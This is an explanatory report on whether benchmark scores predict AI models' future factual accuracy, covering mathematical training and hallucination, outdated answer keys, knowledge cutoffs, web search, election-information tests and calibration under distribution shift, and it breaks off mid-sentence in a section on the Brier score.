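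It is harder to tell whether general capability has become a better predictor. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the company's general measure, according to Artificial Analysis, so the two scores would be correlated to some extent even if nothing else connected them. The benchmark also has only English questions. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025, so it is a poor guide to how a model handles recent changes such as a new minister.

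### What mathematical training does to factual accuracy

Finished models differ in size, data and many other ways, so comparing them can't settle whether training in mathematics helps or harms factual accuracy. Several groups ran experiments on this question in 2025, mostly on small models that anyone could download.

Developers usually train models for mathematics and coding with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models that had been through reinforcement learning with the versions from before that training. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained in and lost 3.19 points in others. The results varied widely. Twelve of the 18 got worse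 outside their training fields, but eight also got worse inside them.

Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in coding. Their scores on tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking barely changed, falling by 0.27 points.

Because the 18 models had been trained differently, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model with identical settings. They gave one copy 40,000 mathematics problems, another 40,000 coding problems, and the third 40,000 problems from other subjects. The mathematics and coding copies both improved at mathematics and coding but got worse on the knowledge tests. When the researchers started from a different model, mathematical training raised scores by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points outside it. Mathematical training therefore helped some fields more than others in both models, but it did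 not consistently do harm. Some of the knowledge tests include a table or document to read, so they measure more than recall.

Gains from training can fail to transfer even between mathematics and coding. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an arithmetic game. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9% to 21%, but its average coding score fell from 67% to 30%.

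*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) looks more directly at false statements. It compares ordinary models with counterparts trained to reason at length, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating a model trained that way. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its ordinary model V3 scored 39.2%. But R1 did worse than V3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with 45.2% against 53.0%. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the true answer from two candidates, R1 scored 51.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while V3 scored 70.6%.

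The same results include a counterexample, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which beat the company's ordinary model GPT-4o on all three factual tests as well as in mathematics. Some of the low scores are also suspicious. One small reasoning model chose the true answer on HaluEval only 11.6% of the time, when random guessing should get about 50%, so it may often have failed to answer in the required form.

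The training method matters a great deal. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and others by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. The table shows their results beside some of Li and Ng's. The HaluEval scores are comparable only within a row because the two teams ran the test separately.

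| Comparison | AIME 2024 | HaluEval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 39.2% → 79.8% | 70.6% → 51.8% | Li and Ng |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 9.3% → 79.2% | 62.6% → 70.2% | Li and Ng |
| Qwen3-14B, before → after reinforcement learning | 13.0% → 55.7% | 35.7% → 40.7% | Huan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, before → after imitation | 13.0% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 2.3% | Huan and colleagues |

Mathematics scores rose sharply in every row, while HaluEval scores rose in two and fell in two. The drop to 2.3% probably reflects more than lost knowledge. The same copy fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on a test of following instructions, so it may have stopped answering in the expected way, which would still give users worse answers.

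Reinforcement learning might encourage false statements partly because of how it usually rewards answers. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing instead of answering "I don't know." Li and Ng also point out that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time never earns a reward. In the simple form of training they analyze, training then does nothing to move the model toward a better answer.

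A different reward also gives credit for each reasoning step that the evidence supports and deducts it for each step that the evidence contradicts. Training a small Qwen model with this reward on a mixture of mathematics and factual questions raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 35.7% to 75.5%, and its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4%. So, at least at this scale, there is no fixed trade-off between the two skills when developers train for both.

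These findings all concern models from 2024 and 2025. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but adds that researchers still disagree about models that have been through all the training developers do before release, which is the kind most people use.

### From a trend across models to a claim about one

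There is a good argument that a high mathematics score is still some evidence of factual accuracy. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the research group Epoch AI can reasonably place them on a single scale of capability. Larger models and better training data improve performance on many tasks at once. Jackson and colleagues themselves found that larger models answered more factual questions correctly, although they did not consistently hallucinate less. The newest models are better than those of 2025 at both mathematics and factual recall.

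This argument is about models in general and gives much weaker support to a claim about a particular model. Suppose that factual accuracy varies across models with a standard deviation of 15 points and has a high correlation, 0.8, with mathematics scores. Knowing a model's mathematics score would then reduce the standard deviation of the prediction error from 15 points to 9 (15 × √(1 − 0.8²)). A 95% range would still extend about 18 points to either side of the predicted accuracy.

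The correlation would also be weaker among the leading models that a buyer is likely to consider, because their mathematics scores are similar. If the spread of mathematics scores in a group is a fraction *u* of the spread among all models, and the underlying relationship stays the same, a correlation of *r* becomes *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). For *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to about 0.32.

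The trend also depends on developers continuing to improve both skills together. Extra training in mathematics may raise a model's mathematics score without improving its factual accuracy. The two copies of Qwen3-14B in the table had AIME scores less than four points apart, so anyone judging them by mathematics alone would have expected them to be about equally good at recognizing false answers.

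A mathematics score is a better guide to how many facts a model has learned than to whether it will answer "I don't know" about those it hasn't. A direct test with 1,000 independent factual questions is better for both, since its margin of error is at most about three points rather than 18.

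## How quickly does a factual-accuracy score go out of date?

Even a large factual test measures a model's accuracy only as of the day of the test. As facts change, the answer key may become outdated, so anyone who reuses the test gets a wrong score. The model's knowledge may also become outdated, so a score that was right at the time no longer describes the accuracy of the answers people get.

SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, gives China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" India now has more people, so a grader who follows its answer key marks the correct answer wrong and gives credit to a model with outdated knowledge.

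An outdated answer key is easier to fix than a model's outdated knowledge. If testers saved the model's answers, they can correct the key and grade the answers again. If the model's knowledge is outdated, its developer has to train it further or connect it to a source of current information.

### Old answer keys

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) checked the answer keys of five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the *time-sensitive* questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025 they used an automated system to search the web for the current answers. They also put the questions to eight models, mostly small ones, released in 2023 and 2024.

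For each question, call the model's answer *m*, the key's answer *k* and the current answer *w*. The three measures are all shares of the time-sensitive questions:

- *Dataset drift score*: the share with *k* ≠ *w*, where the key is out of date.
- *Evaluation misleading rate*: the share with *m* = *w* and *m* ≠ *k*, where the model is right and loses credit for it.
- *Temporal alignment gap*: the share with *m* = *w* minus the share with *m* = *k*. If it is positive, the old key understates the model's accuracy.

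| Benchmark (year) | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Outdated share of whole benchmark | Misleading rate across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 10.5–22.5% |

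The gap was positive in 70% of model-benchmark pairs. Old answer keys can also hide differences between models. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 23.9% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.6% by the old key, but they scored 37.0% and 22.7% against current answers.

The reported drift score for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is 63.78%, which can't be right. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. That answer differed from the answer key on 17.1% of the questions and matched it on 60.7%. The key is therefore current for at least 60.7% of the questions, so the drift can't be more than about 39%. The score may be a copying error, because it is identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on BoolQ. The same coincidence occurs for Natural Questions, so that drift score may be wrong too.

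A reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper calculated that the outdated share of the whole benchmark was only about 3% or less for three of the five benchmarks. The researchers replied that this understates the problem, because the errors arise only among time-sensitive questions. The old answer key lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall score by about 3 points on TruthfulQA and by less than 0.2 on TriviaQA, so it hardly affects a claim about general knowledge based on TriviaQA. For a claim about changing facts, the relevant figure is the outdated share of the time-sensitive questions.

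The reviewers also objected that language models, with limited human checking, picked out the time-sensitive questions, extracted the current answers and decided whether two answers matched. The researchers responded that people had checked samples from each stage. In a sample of 105 current answers, people judged about 90% to be accurate.

The remaining errors are still enough to distort the estimate of drift. If one current answer in ten is wrong, a fully up-to-date key will look 10% outdated. At that rate, SelfAware's real drift would be about 20% instead of 28%, assuming the errors are spread evenly and never match the key.

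Even with that uncertainty, the results don't suggest that answer keys go out of date at a standard rate. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA had almost the same drift, although one was eight years old and the other three. A test's subject matter seems to matter at least as much as its age. Updating a key is also cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 finding current answers to 798 questions, or about six cents each.

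### Where a model's knowledge ends

People usually judge how old a model's knowledge is by the cutoff date its developer declares. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured it instead. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand. They kept questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive, and rejected predictable ones, such as the date of Rosh Hashanah.

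The language model that had drafted the questions also graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answers. The researchers then sorted the scores by date and ran an algorithm that cuts the timeline into stretches, each with its own average score. Every extra cut improves the fit but adds a penalty, so the algorithm keeps only cuts where the scores change sharply. The date of the last sharp drop is a good estimate of when the model's knowledge ends.

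| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Cutoff given by the model itself | Measured drops | Questions declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
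| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Asking a model for its training cutoff works badly. Declared cutoff dates are better but can still mislead. GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its declared cutoff. It declined only a third of the questions about events after that drop, so it gave many wrong answers about events it had not learned about. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last drop, which is less useful than answering correctly but does not mislead users.

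Refusals can also hide a model's real cutoff, because a developer may train the model to decline questions about anything after a certain date even if its training data run later. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately.

They suggest that the earlier of two drops may mark the end of a first phase of training. That may be true of some models, but at least 11 models from nine developers had their first drop between February 19 and 26, 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have finished collecting data in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have drawn on a shared source of web pages that had fewer pages from then on.

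An error of a few months in the cutoff can make a large difference. Suppose finance ministers leave office at random and last two years on average. After *t* years, a share 1 − *e*^(−*t*/2) of the posts will have changed hands. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, 13 months after its declared cutoff and 23 months after its measured one. About 42% of the posts would have changed hands between the declared cutoff and the release, or about 62% counting from the measured cutoff. Uncertain cutoffs also complicate tests that ask models to "forecast" past events.

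### Old knowledge in medical advice

People can miss the effects of an old knowledge cutoff when a question doesn't mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and gave no sign that the information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

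*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a workshop paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tries to isolate this effect. The researchers compared the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines on treating COVID-19. They generated 363 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed, then gave all the models the same questions and instructions.

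GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before June 2023, did much worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B scored above 90%. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from the dates the training data covers, not just from model size.

The study provides strong evidence that models can learn revised advice, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the training cutoff from other differences between the models. The newer models are also more capable, and LLaMA-3.3-70B is more than five times the size of LLaMA-2-13B. Questions about recommendations that stayed the same would be a useful control. If the older models matched the newer ones on those questions and did badly only on the revised ones, their earlier cutoff would be the likely cause. It would also help to count how often the older models chose the 2021 advice over the other wrong options.

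### What web search changes

A search engine can give a model facts it never learned. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new factual test from the previous day's news for about $4. The researchers tested models on 2,350 multiple-choice questions from March 22, 2025, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Without any articles, the largest models in three families scored 54% to 57%, helped on some questions by background knowledge of continuing stories. When given the right article, most models with at least 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 90% to 95%.

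In practice, the model also needs a search tool that finds the right article. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the top three results from two different tools:

| Search tool | Searching one day of news | Searching ten days of news |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning | 77.7% | 68.6% |

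The same model's accuracy varied by almost 25 points across the four cases, so a developer who reports such a score has to name the search tool and the collection it searched as well as the model. Accuracy with DPR also fell nine points when the collection grew from one day to ten, so a score can fall simply because there is more to search.

The open web is harder for models than a saved collection of recent news, partly because it contains so many old pages. A model that knows the current answer may abandon it after reading an outdated page. Jiang and colleagues tested models with and without the passages that accompany BoolQ's questions, some of which are outdated. GPT-4o-mini agreed with current answers more often than with the old answer key, by 4.4 points, when it answered without the passages, but it agreed with the old key more often, by 14.9 points, when it was given them.

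In tests, consumer chatbots also make more errors on recent subjects. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that the error rate in the same test was 26% for lasting topics and 44% for breaking news. Some of that difference may arise because facts are hard to establish while a story is developing.

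de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, separated outdated answers from other wrong ones. In June 2026 they asked six chatbots, with web search switched on, about voting in ten US states. They checked the answers against official sources. Of the answers to ordinary voters' questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. So about half of the plainly wrong answers were wrong because they were old, even though the chatbots could search.

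GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The other four scored between 61% and 66%, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%. Each chatbot answered 150 of these questions once, so chance could explain the gap between the top two but probably not the gap between them and the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its answers. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so outdated answers were probably more common than they would be nationwide.

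After such a test, the developer may replace the model, the search company may change its rankings, and officials may update their websites or leave old pages online. By the November election, voters could no longer use the chatbots in quite the form that the June results described. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works by October 20, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use the same source.

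Such changes may raise accuracy as well as lower it. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers about elections from fall 2025 and winter 2026 and reported improvements. However, the chatbots directed voters to official state election websites less than half the time.

### The voting test before the midterms

Voting information has to be right by a fixed date, and a wrong answer can keep someone from casting a valid vote. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI services during the 2026 campaign: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

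*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

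The services differed widely. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If the researchers asked every service the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude had also done much worse than ChatGPT in June, so the difference between them persisted four months later with a new set of questions. But the 13.9% average combines outdated answers with other errors, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors came from old information.

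McQue (2026) reported the companies' replies for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the consumer product. This is a reasonable objection, and de la Fuente and colleagues list the same limitation for their own test. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. That is the right kind of check, and it largely answers the objection if the comparison was large enough.

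Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, Copilot's October score was already out of date when NPR published it on November 2, the day before the election. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also disputed some of the findings. OpenAI's new source of voting information went live during the month of the test, so an average of answers from before and after the change wouldn't describe either version of ChatGPT well.

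A general accuracy score would barely reflect any of this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app in a recent week. A 1,000-question test that matched that usage would include about five questions on the subject. Getting a third of them wrong would lower Claude's overall score by less than 0.2 percentage points.

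## When can today's score predict next year's?

Nobody can grade next year's answers yet, but a developer can ask how much worse they could be than today's. The best-known result is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). They had in mind programs such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then sorts a new user's.

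### The bound

The theorem covers models that answer yes-or-no questions. Call the test questions "old" and the questions that come up later "new". Leaving out a margin for sampling error, the bound is:

error on new questions ≤ error on old questions + *D* + *λ*

*D* measures how different the new questions are from the old ones. Any two models in the family under study disagree at some rate on the old questions and at some rate on the new ones. *D* is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of models.

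*λ* (lambda) is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new questions that any single model in the family can achieve. It is small when one model could do well on both sets.

Let B be the model with the smallest total error, *λ*, on the old and new questions. The tested model can get a new question wrong only if B is wrong or the two models disagree. They disagree at most *D* more often on the new questions than on the old ones, and they can disagree on an old question only if one of them is wrong. So the tested model's error on new questions is at most its error on old questions, plus *D*, plus B's errors on the two sets, which add up to *λ*. If a model gets 10% of old questions wrong, *D* is 5 points and *λ* is 3 points, it will get at most 18% of new questions wrong.

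An ordinary test measures the model's error on old questions. Estimating *D* requires a sample of new questions but not their answers. Roughly, a developer trains a program to tell old questions from new ones, and *D* is small if even the best such program does badly. But next year's questions don't exist yet, so before release even *D* is partly a guess.

Estimating *D* from samples also adds a margin that grows with the flexibility of the models. Even for a family as simple as a weighted sum of nine features with a cutoff, and with 10,000 questions from each period, the formula adds about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin for a large language model would be far bigger. The bound is therefore useless for calculating a language model's future accuracy, but it shows what a developer would need to know.

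*λ* is the hardest term to know because it includes an error rate on new questions, which nobody can calculate without the correct answers. For example, the answer to "Is Purbaya Indonesia's finance minister?" was yes in August 2026 and no in late September. The wording is the same, so *D* is zero. But a model that always gives the same answer must be wrong in one of the two months, so *λ* is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. If only one answer in ten changes, *λ* can be as low as 10%, and a model's error rate could rise from 10% to 20%.

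Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected correct answers to differ little between the two settings. That assumption is reasonable for proved mathematics and for spam, since people mostly agree on what counts as spam, but it is a poor one for the names of officeholders.

Putting a date in each question doesn't solve the problem. "Was Purbaya the minister in August 2026?" and "Was Purbaya the minister in late September 2026?" each have a permanent answer, but knowing the first doesn't reveal the second. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an abstract example in which old and new points alternate along a line, so that the two sets look almost identical to the simple models in the example. The answer is 0 for every old point and 1 for every new one, so a model that learned the old points perfectly gets nearly all the new ones wrong.

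The same paper proves that no learning method can guarantee success without some correct answers to new questions, even if identical questions keep their answers and the new questions closely resemble the old ones. Assuming that some model in the family does well on both sets, instead of close resemblance, isn't enough either. A developer who wants to predict next year's accuracy therefore has to assume something about how the answers will change.

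### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

Falling accuracy would do less damage if a model's stated confidence fell with it, because users would know to check more of its answers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether the two fall together in image-recognition programs. One method they examined, *temperature scaling*, divides a program's raw scores by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on a held-back sample.

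The researchers then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary images, but calibration got much worse as the distortions grew stronger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When programs trained to read handwritten digits were given images of something else, most methods still produced confident answers.

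*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) later found a similar problem among 13 language models acting as judges, which state a probability that another model's answer is correct. An adjustment to a judge's probabilities that was fitted on one task, such as mathematics, did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another, such as reading comprehension. A simpler adjustment, fitted to 16 graded answers from the new task, did harm in 9%. Most of the judges were small models and the shift was between tasks rather than years, but the result suggests that a few graded answers from the new setting can be more useful than many from the old one.

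Afrin and Shihab also prove that ungraded answers from the new setting can't guarantee calibration without further assumptions. For example, suppose a model without web search names 100 ministers and gives each name 80% confidence. If 80 of the names are right, the model is calibrated. If elections then replace half of those 80 ministers, only 40 names are right, but the model still gives the same names with the same confidence because nothing inside it has changed. At best, its confidence can allow in advance for the chance that a minister has left office.

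Ordinary measures of confidence don't seem to be good at detecting which facts have changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues used dated records of heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners to find facts that had changed after a model's knowledge cutoff. They tested six older open models on facts held back from training. They measured how often each method gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Methods based on uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of error scored between 0.49 and 0.56.

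A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of answers, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a baseline based on how often facts change. This could help a system decide when to search the web. But the researchers trained the classifier on facts they already knew had changed. At release, a developer has no examples of later changes and would have to rely on them being similar to earlier ones.

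Models can also be too suspicious of new facts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could spot made-up references in scientific papers. Most models tended to flag genuine papers published after their training cutoff. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to judge.

Training a model to state its confidence in one subject can make its confidence somewhat more reliable in others. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models that learned to state their confidence on mathematics problems. Their calibration also improved on GPQA's science questions and TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, though it remained imperfect. Neither test measures what happens when a correct answer changes.

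### Predicting scores from earlier scores

Developers' one source of evidence about change is how a model's score varies with the date of the test material. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested how well a record of past scores predicts the next one. They used 19 open models, counting six versions with reasoning switched on as separate models, and 12 datasets of items dated between 1999 and 2025. The tasks included sorting patents by technology, rating the severity of software flaws and answering questions about the news.

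The researchers ran each model on all the material and calculated a separate score for each year. Then they hid the later scores and tried to predict them from the earlier ones. A developer can do the same before release with any test whose questions have dates.

Suppose a model scores 80%, 78%, 75%, 71% and 68% on material from five successive years, and we want to predict its score on the sixth. There are several ways to do it:

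- The mean of the five scores is 74.4%. This is what a benchmark reports when it pools questions from different years, assuming each year has the same number of questions.
- The latest score is 68%.
- A straight line fitted to the five scores falls by 3.1 points a year and predicts 65.1%.

If the sixth score is 66%, the mean is 8.4 points too high, the latest score is 2 points too high and the line is 0.9 points too low. The mean is furthest off because it gives the 80% from five years ago as much weight as last year's 68%.

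Thomas and colleagues found that the mean also did worst on real data. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a model trained to continue series of numbers. LiveCodeBench is a separate coding benchmark, and the researchers used published results on it for 28 models.

| Prediction method | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
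|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Using the latest score instead of the mean reduced the error by about a third for yearly predictions, a fifth for monthly ones and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. The reduction was seven points on LiveCodeBench, but on the main datasets it was about one point for yearly predictions and less than half a point for monthly ones, because pooled scores were already fairly close. The straight line did worse than the latest score for yearly predictions and better for monthly ones, so its success in the invented example doesn't justify extending every trend.

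The remaining error on LiveCodeBench may be largely noise, since no method can predict which months will happen to have hard problems. Its 1,055 problems cover 24 months, or about 44 a month. A 50% score on 44 independent problems has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

Older scores were worse predictors. On the main datasets, the error grew steadily as scores aged from one month to 48, and the largest errors grew most. The error that only one prediction in ten exceeded rose by 2.5 points. The effect was much stronger on LiveCodeBench. With related models grouped into 20 families, the average error there was 8.2 points for a one-month-old score and 18.7 points for a 12-month-old one.

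But newer material isn't always harder. The researchers also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. Both did worse on more recent papers when identifying which paper a scientific passage was citing, and better on more recent articles when answering questions about the news. A rule such as "subtract two points for each year" would therefore have the wrong sign for the news questions. On both tasks, the latest year's score was still the best single predictor of the next year's.

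In another experiment, researchers trained small language models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and measured how well they predicted text from other years. The models did worse as the gap between the years grew, and worse still when the training text came first, which is the situation developers always face. The order probably matters partly because later text still discusses earlier events, while earlier text can't discuss later ones.

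### Choosing between models

A buyer may care less about a model's exact score next year than about which model will be best. Averaging past scores can pick the wrong model. The worst such failure in the study was on a task of sorting research papers by subject. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average past score for each of the 11 years the researchers tried to predict, but a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the best of the 19 models in ten of those years. Llama had done better on the older papers, which kept its average ahead long after Qwen had overtaken it.

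Thomas and colleagues counted a choice as "high-regret" if the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one available. For yearly predictions, using the latest score or Chronos-2 instead of the mean roughly halved the number of high-regret choices.

For monthly predictions, the latest score predicted accuracy better than the mean did, but choosing the model with the best latest score worked worse than choosing the one with the best mean. This can happen because all the models share much of the monthly error. If next month's questions are harder and every model loses four points, a method that predicts the drop will have a smaller error but won't rank the models any better. After the researchers removed the shared error, the latest score's advantage over the mean shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept a 23.3% advantage and improved monthly choices.

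How long a test result remains useful for choosing between models depends on the subject. The researchers compared small models trained on all available years of web text with others trained on only the last five. The model that scored better on the most recent yearly test also did better the following year 97% of the time. Five-year-old results were no better than chance at predicting the better model on general web text (51%), but they still predicted it well on medical and scientific papers.

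### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

The latest score predicts next year's well when accuracy drifts steadily and each test is large. If accuracy isn't changing, the mean of past scores is better because it averages out chance variation. For example, if a model's true accuracy is constant and each yearly score has a standard error of two points, the standard deviation of the prediction error is about 2.2 points for the mean of five years and 2.8 points for the latest score.

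Statisticians have developed ways to choose how much past data to use. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate a model's current error from a window of recent data whose length adapts to the amount of change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies a similar idea to finance. Its method compares each window with all the shorter ones inside it and keeps the longest window that shows no significant shift. It uses a lot of data when little is changing and drops the old data after an abrupt change, but it can detect that change only once some later results are available.

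None of these methods can predict a sudden change unlike any in the past scores. If the model in the invented example scores 45% in the sixth year instead of 66%, the mean gives a forecast that is 29 points too high, the latest score one that is 23 points too high, and the line one that is 20 points too high. When forecasting the seventh year, the latest score is 45%, while the mean of all six years is still 69.5%.

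Breaks like this do happen. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned some accepted answers overnight, and a model's steady past scores would have given no warning. Changes in data collection can also cause breaks. The sharpest yearly change in the web text that Thomas and colleagues studied came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive that supplied all three of their text collections, began covering more websites. The number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

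On questions about current facts, the most predictable break in a model's scores comes at its knowledge cutoff. A trend fitted to scores from before the cutoff would miss the kind of sharp drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured. A developer who knows the rough cutoff date can expect a drop, but needs questions from after the cutoff to measure it.

The main experiment by Thomas and colleagues provides little evidence about this kind of break. The 19 models came out in 2024 and 2025, and most of the test material is older. The scores the researchers tried to predict were "future" only in that they came later in the series, and the models had often already learned from text of the same period. The researchers did check for this on LiveCodeBench. When they used only problems from after each model's cutoff, for both the past scores and the score to be predicted, the latest score still beat the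 mean as a predictor by 39%. That is good evidence for coding, but not for facts that a model has to learn or look up.

The tasks also differ from ordinary use. Most ask the model to classify something or answer a short question, and several supply the text that contains the answer. Only the news questions directly test whether the model recalls changing facts, and they stop in 2020. One dataset asks for summaries of medical papers, but the score depends only on whether the model writes three bullet points of at most 50 words in total, so a summary full of errors could get full marks. None of the tasks is an open conversation in which a person asks follow-up questions or changes the subject. The steady drift that Thomas and colleagues found may not carry over to such conversations, and people may also start asking about different things after release.

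Once a large drop in accuracy has happened, a developer can detect it with few new questions. If the developer expects 66% accuracy and the true figure has dropped to 45%, the score on a random sample of 50 new questions has a standard error of about seven points. The expected shortfall of 21 points is three times that, so the developer would probably notice. By then, however, users may have been getting wrong answers for weeks.

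## How are forecasts scored, and what can be checked before the outcome is known?

Fifty new questions can reveal a drop in factual accuracy because a grader can mark each answer right or wrong. Forecasts are harder to grade because an outcome can prove a forecast false only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. An event that a model gave a 10% chance can still happen without the forecast being wrong. Testers therefore have to judge a model's truthfulness in forecasting from a record of many forecasts, and they need a rule for turning that record into a number.

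### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual scoring rule is the *Brier score*. If a model states a probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is (*p* − *y*)². A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The model's overall score is the average over all its questions, and lower is better. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

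Suppose the model holds the chance of an event to be *q* but states *p*. By its own lights, its expected score is

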